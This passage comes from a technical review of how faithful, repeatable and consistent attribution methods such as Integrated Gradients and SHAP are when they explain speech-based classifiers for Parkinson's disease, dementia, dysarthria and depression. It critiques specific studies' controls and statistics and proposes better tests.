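Mancini and colleagues also trained an auxiliary classifier to detect Parkinson's disease from the maps. It reached an accuracy of 0.89 with Integrated Gradients maps, compared with 0.82 for a classifier trained on the original spectrograms. One reading is that Integrated Gradients keeps the parts of the speech that matter and removes distractions.

However, the maps may also encode HuBERT's decision. By completeness, the signed cells of an Integrated Gradients map add up to HuBERT's output for the recording minus its output for the baseline. Suppose the baseline is silence, which HuBERT scores at 0.50. A map that sums to +0.35 then comes from a recording scored at 0.85, and a map that sums to −0.30 comes from one scored at 0.20. The auxiliary classifier could recover HuBERT's decision by adding up the cells, without using their positions.

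Taking absolute values or rescaling each map would destroy this total, but the pattern of high and low scores could still contain other traces of the decision. Integrated Gradients maps also tend to retain an outline of the input. The auxiliary classifier may therefore receive information about both the speech and HuBERT's decision, whereas the comparison classifier receives only the speech.

The split between speakers matters here too, because HuBERT learned from its training speakers' diagnoses and its maps for those speakers may reflect memorised labels. A fair test of the auxiliary classifier needs maps from a HuBERT model that never trained on the test speakers. In that test, a classifier that only copied HuBERT's decisions would be right about as often as HuBERT. If HuBERT was about 81% accurate, as in La Quatra and colleagues' experiments, copying would not explain an accuracy of 89%,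 and the maps would have to contain information beyond HuBERT's decisions.

The gap between 0.82 and 0.89 is also uncertain. Among 100 speakers, it is about seven people, and its standard error is about five percentage points if the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated.

A simple control would shuffle the cells within each map, which keeps the total but removes all information about time and frequency. If the auxiliary classifier still reached 0.89, the locations of the highlighted cells would have contributed nothing. Without this control, the result shows that the maps contain information about the diagnosis, but not that HuBERT used the highlighted cells.

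*Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* varies the information in the recordings, the type of network and the pretraining language, and compares the resulting accuracies instead of using attribution maps. The results indicate that linguistic markers are an important part of what distinguishes patients' speech. This approach needs no baseline or mask, but it describes what helps classifiers in general and cannot explain one patient's prediction.

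### A dementia model that fills in a blank

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde compared three BERT-based models on the 48 ADReSS test transcripts. They trained all three on the 108 ADReSS training transcripts and on 105 transcripts from the Carolina Conversations Collection, which contains longer interviews about health. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

One of the models makes a diagnosis by filling in a blank, a task similar to BERT's pretraining. A template introduces the transcript, then adds the words "Patient has diagnosis" followed by BERT's mask token, which marks the blank. The model scores possible words for the blank. "Healthy" counts towards a healthy label, while "dementia", "alzheimer's", "disfluent" and "disordered" count towards dementia.

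An ordinary BERT classifier predicts from a special token at the start of the text, whose vector represents the whole input. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde trained one such classifier on plain transcripts and another on transcripts inside the same template as the prompt-based model. The second classifier's input includes the blank, but the classifier does not predict from it. Comparing this classifier with the prompt-based model separates the effect of the template's wording from that of predicting at the blank.

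The prompt-based model averaged 82.9% accuracy and each of the two ordinary classifiers averaged 80.8%, a difference of one person among the 48 test speakers. Across all 240 decisions (48 speakers and five seeds), the prompt-based model alone was right 20 times, and both ordinary classifiers were right 17 times when it was wrong. The classifier trained on plain transcripts was slightly better at ranking patients above controls, with a score of 0.891 against 0.876. The models are about equally good at the task, so large differences between their explanations are unlikely to come from one model being much weaker.

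### Diagnostic information inside the network

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used probes to find out where the networks hold diagnostic information. Each probe is a logistic regression that predicts the diagnosis from one of the network's internal vectors, while the network stays fixed. They report macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, weights patients and controls equally, and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

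Probes on the final layer of the prompt-based model scored 0.799 using the vector at the blank and 0.755 using the summary token. A probe on the summary token of the classifier trained on plain transcripts scored 0.770. When Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde shuffled the diagnoses, the scores for the prompt-based model fell to about 0.47, so the probes were detecting real differences between the groups.

The blank scored higher than the summary token with a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible for this one-sided test with five seeds. All five seeds use the same speakers, so the p-value does not show that the result would hold for other people. The comparison also depends on the layer. The summary token of the classifier trained on plain transcripts scored 0.804 at layer 5 of 12, slightly higher than the blank at any layer. Predicting at the blank seems to concentrate the information there rather than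 add to it.

Probes show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. In the ordinary classifier with the template, a probe on the final vector at the blank scored 0.766, even though that vector has no effect on the model's predictions.

### The words that Integrated Gradients highlighted

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used Integrated Gradients to score how much each word or word fragment contributed to the predicted probability of dementia. For the prompt-based model, they averaged each word's scores over its occurrences and the five seeds, leaving out rare words. The words with the highest positive averages were "reach", "out", "something", "anything" and "cookies". The words with the most negative averages, which pushed predictions towards "healthy", were "okay", "lid", "guess", "cabinets" and "curtains".

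Much of this is simply vocabulary for describing the Cookie Theft picture. "Uh" also had a negative average, although fillers can be a sign of cognitive impairment. Some of the averages are based on very little speech. "Reach" had the highest average, at +0.254, but it occurs only 11 times in the test set, in eight transcripts, and its score had a standard deviation of 0.19 between seeds.

Some of these words are easy to interpret clinically. "Something" and "anything" could suggest that the speaker had trouble finding a more specific noun. Software can now produce such interpretations too. The framework in *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026) combines SHAP scores for words with linguistic features and uses a large language model to generate explanations. If the scores are unfaithful, such a system could produce a fluent clinical explanation that has little to do with the prediction.

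### Masking and restoring the top-scored words

The table shows Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's deletion and insertion results for the words with the highest positive scores. Each value is the average change in the predicted probability of dementia, followed by the standard deviation across seeds. Positive values support the explanation.

| Model | Test | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
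| Prompt-based | Deletion | 0.008 ± 0.016 | 0.006 ± 0.013 | −0.032 ± 0.014 |
| Prompt-based | Insertion | −0.019 ± 0.019 | −0.035 ± 0.040 | −0.092 ± 0.061 |
| Ordinary, plain transcript | Deletion | 0.026 ± 0.029 | 0.014 ± 0.033 | 0.007 ± 0.028 |
| Ordinary, plain transcript | Insertion | 0.037 ± 0.023 | 0.081 ± 0.039 | 0.122 ± 0.056 |
| Ordinary, with template | Deletion | 0.030 ± 0.028 | 0.043 ± 0.041 | 0.026 ± 0.044 |
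| Ordinary, with template | Insertion | 0.028 ± 0.019 | 0.079 ± 0.029 | 0.123 ± 0.042 |

Restoring words that supposedly supported a dementia prediction made that prediction less likely in the prompt-based model, but more likely in both ordinary classifiers, by up to 12 percentage points. The template's wording alone therefore does not explain the negative results. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that the cause is how the model makes its prediction at the blank.

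With five seeds, an average must be at least 1.24 standard deviations from zero to differ significantly from it at the 5% level. All the insertion results for the ordinary classifiers pass this threshold. The prompt-based model's negative results pass it only at 50%, and no model's positive deletion results pass it. The evidence that the ordinary classifiers have more faithful explanations therefore comes entirely from the insertion test.

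As written, the definition of that test starts from a transcript with only the top-scored words masked, which would give the same results as deletion. The published results differ, so the experiment probably started with every word masked.

A fully masked transcript could affect the three models differently. The prompt-based model's words for dementia include "disfluent" and "disordered", which reasonably describe a text full of gaps. It might therefore give such a text a high probability of dementia, and restoring any words would lower it. Masking half the words in the deletion test raised the probability by 0.032, which fits this idea. If the ordinary classifiers treat a fully masked text as healthy, restoring any words would raise their probability of dementia, whether or not the words were well chosen.

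Masking and restoring random words would test these possibilities, but the study has no such control. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde do warn that the results at 50% may partly reflect how unfamiliar the masked texts are.

Their other experiment offers a partial substitute. They repeated the tests with words ranked by absolute score, so the top half included words that pushed strongly towards "healthy". In the classifier trained on plain transcripts, masking that half raised the probability of dementia by 0.33, whereas masking the top half of the positive ranking lowered it by 0.01. If both tests masked the same number of words, the difference of 0.34 must come from which words were masked. If the scores were unrelated to the model's behaviour, both rankings would have selected arbitrary halves of each transcript, and masking either half would have had a similar effect on average.

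The corresponding difference is 0.41 for the ordinary classifier with the template and 0.15 for the prompt-based model. The scores therefore seem to contain some information about how all three models behave, but much less about the prompt-based one.

### Evidence that belongs to no single word

Word scores can miss diagnostic information that a model uses, because the evidence may be something the speaker left out. Suppose a model starts at a 0.90 probability of dementia and subtracts 0.10 for each of eight details of the Cookie Theft picture that the speaker mentions. A woman who mentions only the boy and the cookie jar gets a probability of 0.70. It is that high because she left out the other six details, but her transcript has no words for those details to highlight.

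With a fully masked transcript as the baseline, "boy" and "jar" each get −0.10, and every other word gets 0. No word in her transcript then gets a positive score, although the model predicts dementia. A probe on the model's internal count of details could still recover the diagnosis well. A deletion test on the top-ranked words would find no effect, because the words left to mask have no influence.

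Some of the published word scores fit this pattern. "Lid", "cabinets", "curtains" and "washing" all had negative averages, as they would if the model treated mentions of details as a sign of health. But "reach" and "cookies" also describe the picture and had positive averages, so a simple count of details cannot fully explain the scores.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suggest that the prompt-based model's evidence may lie in interactions between the transcript, the template and the possible words for the blank. Their published word lists leave out the template's words, so any credit that Integrated Gradients assigned to those words would not appear in the lists.

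They recommend examining properties of the whole transcript, such as how informative it is, and testing changes to those properties directly. For the woman above, a researcher could add a sentence about the overflowing sink and see whether her predicted probability falls. This would test the effect of the omission, which scores for individual words can't measure.

The study covers one template and one pair of corpora, so other prompt-based models may behave differently. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also computed SHAP scores for one seed of the prompt-based model but did not run deletion or insertion tests on those scores.

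### Tests on dysarthria and depression

*Towards Dys-XAI* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of explanation, which scores training recordings instead of parts of the input. The classifier rates the severity of dysarthria in TORGO recordings. At several points during training, the method compares the gradients for a training recording and a test recording. If the gradients point in similar directions, a training step on one recording would also have reduced the error on the other, so the training recording gets a positive influence score.

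To check these scores, Wu and colleagues removed the 20% of training recordings with the most influence on a given severity level and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on severe dysarthria fell from 72.3% to 43.1%, and accuracy on moderate dysarthria fell from 36.8% to 0.3%. Removing a random 20% changed accuracy by less than two points.

This experiment includes the random control that the Parkinson's and dementia studies lack, but the control doesn't match the severity mix of the recordings that the method selects. For moderate test speech, moderate training recordings had an average influence of 21,570, compared with 5,400 for mild ones and 2,031 for severe ones. Removing the most influential 20% could therefore remove most of the moderate examples, while random removal takes about a fifth of every level. A classifier with few moderate examples left will rarely predict "moderate", even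 if the method is no better than chance at ranking recordings within the moderate level. A better control would randomly remove as many recordings from each severity level as the method does.

The opposite test has the same problem. Removing the 20% of recordings with the lowest influence raised accuracy on severe speech to 81.1%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the loss of noisy or mislabelled recordings. But removing examples of the competing levels would also make the classifier predict "severe" more often. The influence scores were still useful for inspecting the data, because several of the top-ranked recordings for severe speech were nearly silent. Wu and colleagues show SHAP scores for one severe case as a comparison, but they did not test whether those scores were faithful.

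Kim, Oh and colleagues report "explanation accuracies" of 74% for SHAP and 79% for Integrated Gradients in *Attribution-Based XAI for Dysarthria Assessment*. These figures measure agreement with speech-language pathologists, so they reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness. If the model ignored a patient's irregular pauses, a faithful explanation would give pause regularity an attribution near zero. The pathologists would still rate the pauses as impaired, so the comparison could count that attribution as an error.

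Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, used SHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction, to select acoustic features from the extended DAIC-WOZ data. They checked their findings with significance tests and comparisons between demographic groups. Good accuracy after this selection shows that the chosen features help identify depression in that dataset. It does not show that the SHAP values correctly describe the model that produced them, because a classifier retrained on the selected features is a different model.

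## Whether retrained models and different methods give the same explanation

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the behaviour of the model it describes. Researchers can also compare explanations with each other. They test repeatability by retraining a classifier and checking whether the same method, such as Integrated Gradients, still highlights the same words. To test method agreement, they check whether SHAP and Integrated Gradients explain a single trained model's prediction in the same way.

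Agreement between retrained models or between methods does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. A program that highlighted the loudest fifth of every recording, without running the classifier, would give the same explanation however often the model was retrained. Integrated Gradients with a silent baseline would give digitally silent pauses a score of zero after every retraining, even if every version of the model relied on them. SHAP would also score them zero if it replaced absent frames with silence.

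Low repeatability can come from the classifier rather than the explanation method. Suppose a team trains a dementia classifier twice, and the first version relies on pauses while the second relies on vocabulary. Faithful explanations of the two versions have to differ. The team then needs a more stable classifier, which training on more speakers might provide. A better attribution method would only describe the instability more accurately.

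To tell these cases apart, the team can make the same change to the input of both models. If the top word is "um" for one version and "thing" for the other, they can mask "um" in both. If the probability fell by 0.10 in the first version and 0.01 in the second, that would suggest the models really differ. If it fell by 0.05 in both, at least one explanation would probably be misleading. The usual precautions for deletion tests apply, including a random control.

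### Nine versions of one speech model

Shen and colleagues measured repeatability, which they call reliability, for wav2vec 2.0. They adapted the same pretrained network to each of three tasks nine times, changing only the random seed. The first two tasks, identifying the speaker and the speaker's gender, used 12,040 recordings of 40 people from Common Voice, a public collection of read sentences. The third was to identify the action, object and location in a spoken command.

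Their measure compares the top 20% of scores from two of the nine models. If Tᵢ is the set of top-scored positions for model i, then

agreement between models i and j = average over recordings of |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / |Tᵢ|

A five-second recording contains about 250 frames of 20 milliseconds, so the top 20% is 50 frames. If two models share 25 of their top 50 frames, their agreement is 50%. Two random sets of 50 would share 10 frames on average, an agreement of 20%. Nine models form 36 pairs, and Shen and colleagues report the median and spread of agreement over these pairs.

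The study compared plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, feature ablation and LIME, but not SHAP. Feature ablation and LIME both alter parts of the input and observe the output. Feature ablation removes one part at a time, while LIME removes many random combinations. The methods scored the waveform, a spectrogram, or the vectors from the network's first block, and all except plain gradients used silence as the baseline.

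Integrated Gradients was usually the most repeatable method on fine-grained input, but its agreement stayed below 50% on most tasks. The best result was a median agreement of about 70% for gender, using the internal vectors, though agreement varied widely between pairs. LIME's agreement was often barely above chance. The choice of method generally mattered more than the choice between waveform, spectrogram and vectors.

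Averaging scores over whole words did not reduce the disagreement between models, although Shen and colleagues had expected it to smooth out small differences. Averaging should have removed much of the disagreement if the models had differed only in which of several neighbouring frames they highlighted, so the differences probably extended over longer stretches of speech.

Removing whole words from the input, instead of averaging frame scores afterwards, gave much higher agreement on the three command tasks. Commands such as "turn on the lights" depend on particular words, so removing one of them has a large effect in every model. Agreement was lower for location than for action and object, perhaps because several words in a command can reveal the location. Word removal did not give consistently repeatable explanations for speaker or gender, where the evidence is spread over the whole recording.

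The word-level measure is also coarser. The top 20% of a five-word command is a single word, so agreement between two models is either complete or zero.

### Did the nine models work in the same way?

Shen and colleagues assume that the nine models use similar evidence because they start from the same pretrained network and perform almost equally well, with accuracy of at least 99% on every task. They also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when the models always agree. Kappa was at least 0.98 across all test recordings, but between 0.36 and 0.68 across those that at least one model got wrong.

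Matching predictions make it more plausible that two models rely on the same cues, but don't prove it. Pitch and vowel quality can both reveal a speaker's gender, so two models could label every recording correctly using different cues. Some of the low agreement may therefore reflect real differences between the models. Another possible cause, suggested by Shen and colleagues, is that any one short frame has a very small and noisy effect because neighbouring frames carry much the same information.

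Integrated Gradients may also look more repeatable than it is. With a silent baseline, quiet frames tend to get small scores whatever a model has learned. If the top 20% always came from the louder half of a recording, two otherwise unrelated rankings would share 40% of their top frames on average. The published chance level does not account for this overlap because it comes from shuffling the scores across the whole recording. A stricter control would measure how well the explanations agree between networks with random weights.

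### What may carry over to clinical speech

The experiment included no clinical task, so its percentages do not apply directly to dementia or Parkinson's classifiers. The difference between its tasks is more useful, because signs of Parkinson's disease in the voice, such as roughness or a narrow pitch range, can run through a whole recording, much like the cues to a speaker's identity. Frame-level explanations of a Parkinson's classifier could therefore be as hard to reproduce as those of a classifier that identifies speakers. Scoring whole words instead of frames is impossible for a held vowel, which contains no words.

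Dementia classifiers that read transcripts look more like the command tasks because their input divides naturally into words. But a picture description contains many partly redundant signs of dementia, while a command often depends on one or two words. The lower agreement for location suggests that such redundancy makes explanations less repeatable, even when the units are whole words.

Clinical models also have much less training data, which leaves more room for them to differ. ADReSS has 108 training speakers, while Shen and colleagues trained each of their models on thousands of recordings. A clinical version of the experiment should resample the speakers as well as change the seed. Changing only the seed would understate the problem, because a clinic needs to know whether the explanation would hold if the researchers had recruited different patients.

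For named acoustic features, part of the instability may be easy to remove by adding up the scores within each group of related features before comparing models. Suppose average loudness scores +0.12 and median loudness scores 0 in one trained model, and the two scores are swapped in a retrained model. The top features differ, but loudness as a whole scores +0.12 in both models, so the explanations agree at the level a clinician cares about.

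### Repeatability in dementia studies

Shankar and colleagues reviewed 13 dementia studies, three of which checked whether explanations stayed stable across cross-validation folds. The correlations ranged from 0.65 to 0.82. Shankar and colleagues call this moderate consistency, but they don't name the three studies or the type of correlation.

Even a correlation of 0.82 allows large changes at the top of a chart. If it is a rank correlation over ten features, it could mean that the most important feature dropped to sixth place and the next five each moved up one. A clinician who looked only at the three longest bars would then see a different explanation, without the feature that had ranked first.

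Comparing explanations across folds is also an easy test of agreement, because the training sets overlap. Any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their speakers, and in ten-fold cross-validation they share eight ninths. Models trained on separate groups of patients would probably agree less.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde provide more detailed evidence. They trained their prompt-based dementia model with five seeds and reported how much each word's Integrated Gradients score varied. Some scores were quite stable across seeds, such as those for "curtains" (mean −0.098, standard deviation 0.020) and "uh" (mean −0.078, standard deviation 0.024). Others varied much more, such as the score for "cookies" (mean +0.113, standard deviation 0.191). If the scores are normally distributed across seeds, more than a quarter of training runs would give "cookies" a negative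 average score, which would reverse the word's apparent effect on the prediction.

Among the ten most positive and ten most negative words, only seven have an average more than twice as large as the standard deviation. Picking the 20 most extreme of 163 words also favours those whose averages were exaggerated by chance, so a new set of seeds would probably give many of them scores closer to zero.

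Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde note that averaging over seeds produces a steadier list. But a clinic would normally use one trained model, and the average may not describe it. For the averaged explanation to be faithful, the clinic would have to average the predictions of all five models too. Integrated Gradients is linear, so if all five models use the same baseline and units, the average of their explanations is exactly the explanation of their average prediction.

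### The same speech, transcribed differently

An explanation can change even if the model and the speaker stay the same, because the software that prepares the recording has changed. Heitz and colleagues (2024) measured how much language features shift when automatic transcripts replace manual ones. According to Shankar and colleagues, the most stable features were average word length and a moving-average measure of vocabulary variety. The least stable was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, a readability score that estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

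grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

One reason for the difference may be that the formula depends on sentence length. Speech has no full stops, so a person or a program has to decide where sentences end. A picture description of 100 words and 130 syllables gets a grade of 3.65 if the transcript divides it into ten sentences and 7.55 if it divides it into five, even though the average word length is the same.

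In a linear model with a coefficient of −0.1 log-odds per grade, moving the full stops would lower this speaker's marginal SHAP value by 0.39, even though her words were the same. If automatic transcription raised every speaker's grade by the same amount, the background average would rise too and the attribution would not change. Transcription distorts the attribution when its errors differ between speakers, or when the team transcribed the background data in another way.

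Heitz and colleagues' stability figures describe the features, so they don't directly show how much the SHAP ranking moved. Any study that uses transcripts could test this by transcribing the same recordings with two programs, explaining the same model's predictions on both sets of transcripts, and reporting how often the top features change.

### Six ways to measure agreement

The standard measures of agreement between explanation methods come from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree.

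The data scientists mostly looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared directly. That objection is weaker for SHAP and Integrated Gradients when they explain the same output with the same baseline, because both sets of scores then add up to the same total.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. To see how they differ, consider two explanations of a dementia prediction that is 0.30 above the baseline:

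| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Long pauses | +0.18 | +0.07 |
| Narrow vocabulary | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Slow speech | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| Lively pitch | −0.03 | +0.05 |

The first four measures look only at the top features, ranked by absolute score. Here they use the top three.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
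| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and the same sign | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.2 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 3/6 |

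The same two explanations can agree completely on one measure and not at all on another. A paper that reports "high agreement" should therefore name the measure and give the agreement expected by chance. With seven features, any two top-five lists share at least three features, and random lists share 71% of their features on average. For top-ten lists drawn from the 88 eGeMAPS features, the random average is only 11%.

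### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied six attribution methods, including KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models for criminal records, credit applications, news texts and photographs, but not speech. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, which have seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings on several predictions. The methods generally disagreed more on the credit data, which have 20 features, and they disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

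The news texts are the closest to clinical transcripts. On these texts, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words, meaning they gave fewer than one word in ten the same rank. These scores are low partly because rank agreement is a strict measure. Two lists of the same 11 words score zero if the second list moves the top word to the bottom and every other word up one. KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

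On photographs, explanation methods seemed to agree more when they scored larger units. The rank correlation was 0.90 between KernelSHAP and LIME, which scored whole regions of an image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and an average of noisy gradients, which scored single pixels. Because the two pairs differed in method as well as unit size, this comparison can't show that larger units cause agreement. It is still consistent with the better results that Shen and colleagues got from removing whole words.

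Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, but this preference is not evidence that its explanations are faithful to the model. A clinician who received both explanations would have even less basis for choosing than these practitioners did.

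### Disagreement caused by the baseline

Many of these conflicts may arise because the methods measure different things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) repeated the comparison on the criminal records and also found low agreement between rankings. But when it compared scores for one feature at a time across many people, most methods other than plain gradients gave highly correlated scores.

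Their simulated data show how both can be true. The outcome is the sum of several terms, including two features, X₁ and X₂, that each have a coefficient of 1. X₁ averages 0 and X₂ averages 2. For a person with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2.2, a perfectly trained model gives these attributions:

| Baseline | X₁ | X₂ | Higher-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 2.2 | X₂ |
| Average values | 1 | 0.2 | X₁ |

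Both rows are exact. The first compares the person with someone whose features are all zero, and the second with an average person. Changing the baseline lowers everybody's score for X₂ by 2 points. The two sets of X₂ scores therefore correlate perfectly across people, even though the ranking of this person's features reverses.

On a clinical model with named features, Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree because they compare the patient with different reference values. This can happen when a researcher gives Integrated Gradients a baseline of zeros and uses the training speakers as SHAP's background data. If the researcher standardised every feature on those same speakers, zero is each feature's average, so this cause of disagreement disappears for a linear model. It returns if the SHAP background contains only healthy controls, because SHAP then compares the patient with those controls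 while Integrated Gradients still compares the patient with the average training speaker.

Koenen and Wright put plain gradients in a separate group because gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in an input, and don't divide the prediction among the inputs. In the simulation, the gradient for X₂ is about 1 for everyone, whatever their value of X₂. It measures something different from SHAP, so a disagreement between them doesn't mean that either method has failed.

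### Exact answers that still differ

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can disagree even when both are exact and use the same baseline, as in the earlier example where the score was the smaller of two signs. They can also disagree when features are multiplied together. Suppose the score is f = x₁²x₂, where x₁ is pause length and x₂ is slowness. Both features are 1 for the patient and 0 at the baseline, so each method divides a score of 1 between them.

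On the straight path, both features equal α at every point. Integrated Gradients therefore gives

pause length: ∫₀¹ 2α × α dα = 2/3

slowness: ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3

SHAP uses only the four combinations in which each feature is either at its baseline or at the patient's value. The score is 1 when both features are at the patient's value and 0 in the other three combinations. Whichever feature changes to the patient's value second adds the whole point, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature 1/2.

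Both calculations are correct. Integrated Gradients gives pause length more credit because the score responds more strongly to it along the path, whereas SHAP splits the credit equally because neither feature changes the score on its own. If the score were x₁⁹x₂ instead, Integrated Gradients would give 0.9 and 0.1, while SHAP would still give 0.5 each.

If a model only adds up separate functions of its features, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each feature the change in its own function, so exact results with the same baseline must agree. If such results differ, the model combines at least some features in some way other than adding. Agreement does not show that the model only adds, because for x₁x₂ both methods give 1/2 to each feature even though the model multiplies them.

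Under Sarpong and Commey's stricter principle, a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and way of altering inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients never share all four, because SHAP switches features on and Integrated Gradients moves them along a line. The x₁²x₂ example suggests that the principle is too strict for this pair. If both methods use the same baseline and output and are computed exactly, the remaining difference comes from how the model combines its features.

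### SHAP and Integrated Gradients on one dementia model

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ran Partition SHAP on their prompt-based dementia model for all 48 test transcripts and compared each word's average SHAP score with its average Integrated Gradients score. The methods agreed on the direction of 11 of the 20 words at the two ends of the Integrated Gradients ranking. The rank correlation was 0.362.

Those figures are close to what chance would produce. If SHAP's signs were coin flips, 11 or more of the 20 would match about 41% of the time. With 20 independent words, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.45 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The result gives little evidence that the methods agree on individual words, but 20 words are too few to rule out moderate agreement.

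Both methods did highlight similar kinds of words. The highest SHAP scores went to words that describe the picture, such as "fall", "reach", "cookie" and "dish", and to conversational words such as "well" and "oh". This similarity is weak evidence that the methods agree, because descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture consist largely of such words. Two methods that chose common words at random would probably show the same pattern.

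Another difference is that the SHAP scores come from one seed, while the Integrated Gradients scores are averages over five. The score for "cookies" varied so much between seeds that some of the conflicting signs may be due to retraining. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same seed and compare their agreement with the agreement between Integrated Gradients scores from two different seeds. If the scores from the two seeds also agreed on only 11 of the 20 words, there would be no reason to attribute the conflicting signs to the choice of method.

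Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde use SHAP to check how much the explanation depends on the method, and they conclude that the word-level explanation is sensitive to the choice of method. They add that this alone does not show that either set of scores is unfaithful. However, their data do rule out the claim that a second method confirmed the meaning of the highlighted words.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

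Sarpong and Commey propose a four-step procedure for investigating such conflicts:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a much larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps do not explain it.

In the dementia comparison, both methods explained the probability of dementia, and Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde processed the words the same way for both, so there is no obvious problem at the first step. Other studies could fail this step if one tool explains log-odds and the other the probability, or if one scores whole words and the other word fragments.

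The second step would be to compare the Integrated Gradients baseline with whatever Partition SHAP put in place of hidden words. The model may predict quite different values for a text of mask tokens and an all-zero vector, and the two sets of scores would then have different totals. Their signs could therefore conflict even if both methods ranked the words similarly.

Approximation error is also a real possibility. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde limited Partition SHAP to 500 model evaluations per transcript, although a transcript of 100 fragments could need around 10,000. When the method reaches its limit, it can leave a phrase undivided and split the phrase's attribution among its words. Repeating the analysis on a few transcripts with a limit of 10,000 would show whether the signs change.

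Before its first step, the procedure also needs a check that both methods explain the same trained model. Sarpong and Commey assume that they do, but this was not the case in the dementia comparison or in the depression study that explained XGBoost instead of its final system.

### What a study should report

Many of these checks are impossible if a paper gives only the name of the method. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to clinical speech and come from different imaginary studies.

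| Item | What to report | Example for a speech classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data and explained output | Log-odds of dementia for one ten-second segment |
| 2 | Scored units and any processing of the scores | Absolute scores, averaged within words |
| 3 | Baseline or background data | 50 healthy controls of similar age |
| 4 | Value function or way of altering inputs | Marginal, with values drawn from the controls |
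| 5 | Path or sampling design | Straight path with 200 steps |
| 6 | Axioms that the method satisfies | Completeness and symmetry |
| 7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Spread of scores over ten KernelSHAP runs |
| 8 | Result of a sanity check | Change in the chart after shuffling the diagnoses |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Deletion with a random control, and the effect of slight noise |
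| 10 | Known weaknesses in this setting | Ten overlapping loudness features |

A completed checklist can fit in a short paragraph. Sarpong and Commey give an example for an imaginary credit-risk model, including the number of records used as background data (1,000) and a warning that two of the model's 14 features have a correlation of 0.71. They propose the checklist but do not test whether it improves published studies.

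The ten-item list also omits what happens when researchers retrain the model, which matters for small clinical datasets. The seventh item covers random variation in the attribution method, and the stability measures in the ninth concern small changes to the input. Sarpong and Commey discuss the uncertainty from retraining separately, as an open problem, because a trained model is one of many that the same procedure could have produced.

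A clinical study could fill the gap by retraining its classifier on, for example, 20 random samples of the training speakers and explaining the same test recordings each time. For each patient, it could report how often each feature ranked in the top three and how often its sign changed. If long pauses ranked first in 19 of the 20 models, a clinician could expect a retrained model to highlight them too, but if they ranked first in only eight, one model's chart would be a poor guide to the next model's.

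## When a classifier relies on recording conditions instead of the disorder

An explanation can be faithful and recur after every retraining, yet still describe a cue unrelated to the patient's health. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it predicts the label in one dataset but isn't part of the disorder. Suppose a hospital records its patients in a room with a fan and its healthy volunteers in a quiet office. A classifier can separate the groups by the fan noise alone, and it will do just as well on new speakers from the same two rooms.

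Suppose also that SHAP attributes most of one patient's result to a measure of breathiness. If the model actually relies on her pauses, the explanation is wrong, and a better attribution method might correct it. If the model does rely on the breathiness measure, but that measure picks up noise from the fan, the explanation is right and the problem is in the model. A better attribution method would still attribute most of the result to breathiness.

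Faithfulness tests can only detect an explanation that is wrong about the model. If filtering out the fan noise lowers the patient's predicted probability from 0.80 to 0.45, while filtering out other sounds of similar strength barely changes it, the explanation passes a deletion test with a proper control. But the test uses only one model and one recording, so it cannot show why the patients' recordings contain fan noise, which depends on how the corpus was collected.

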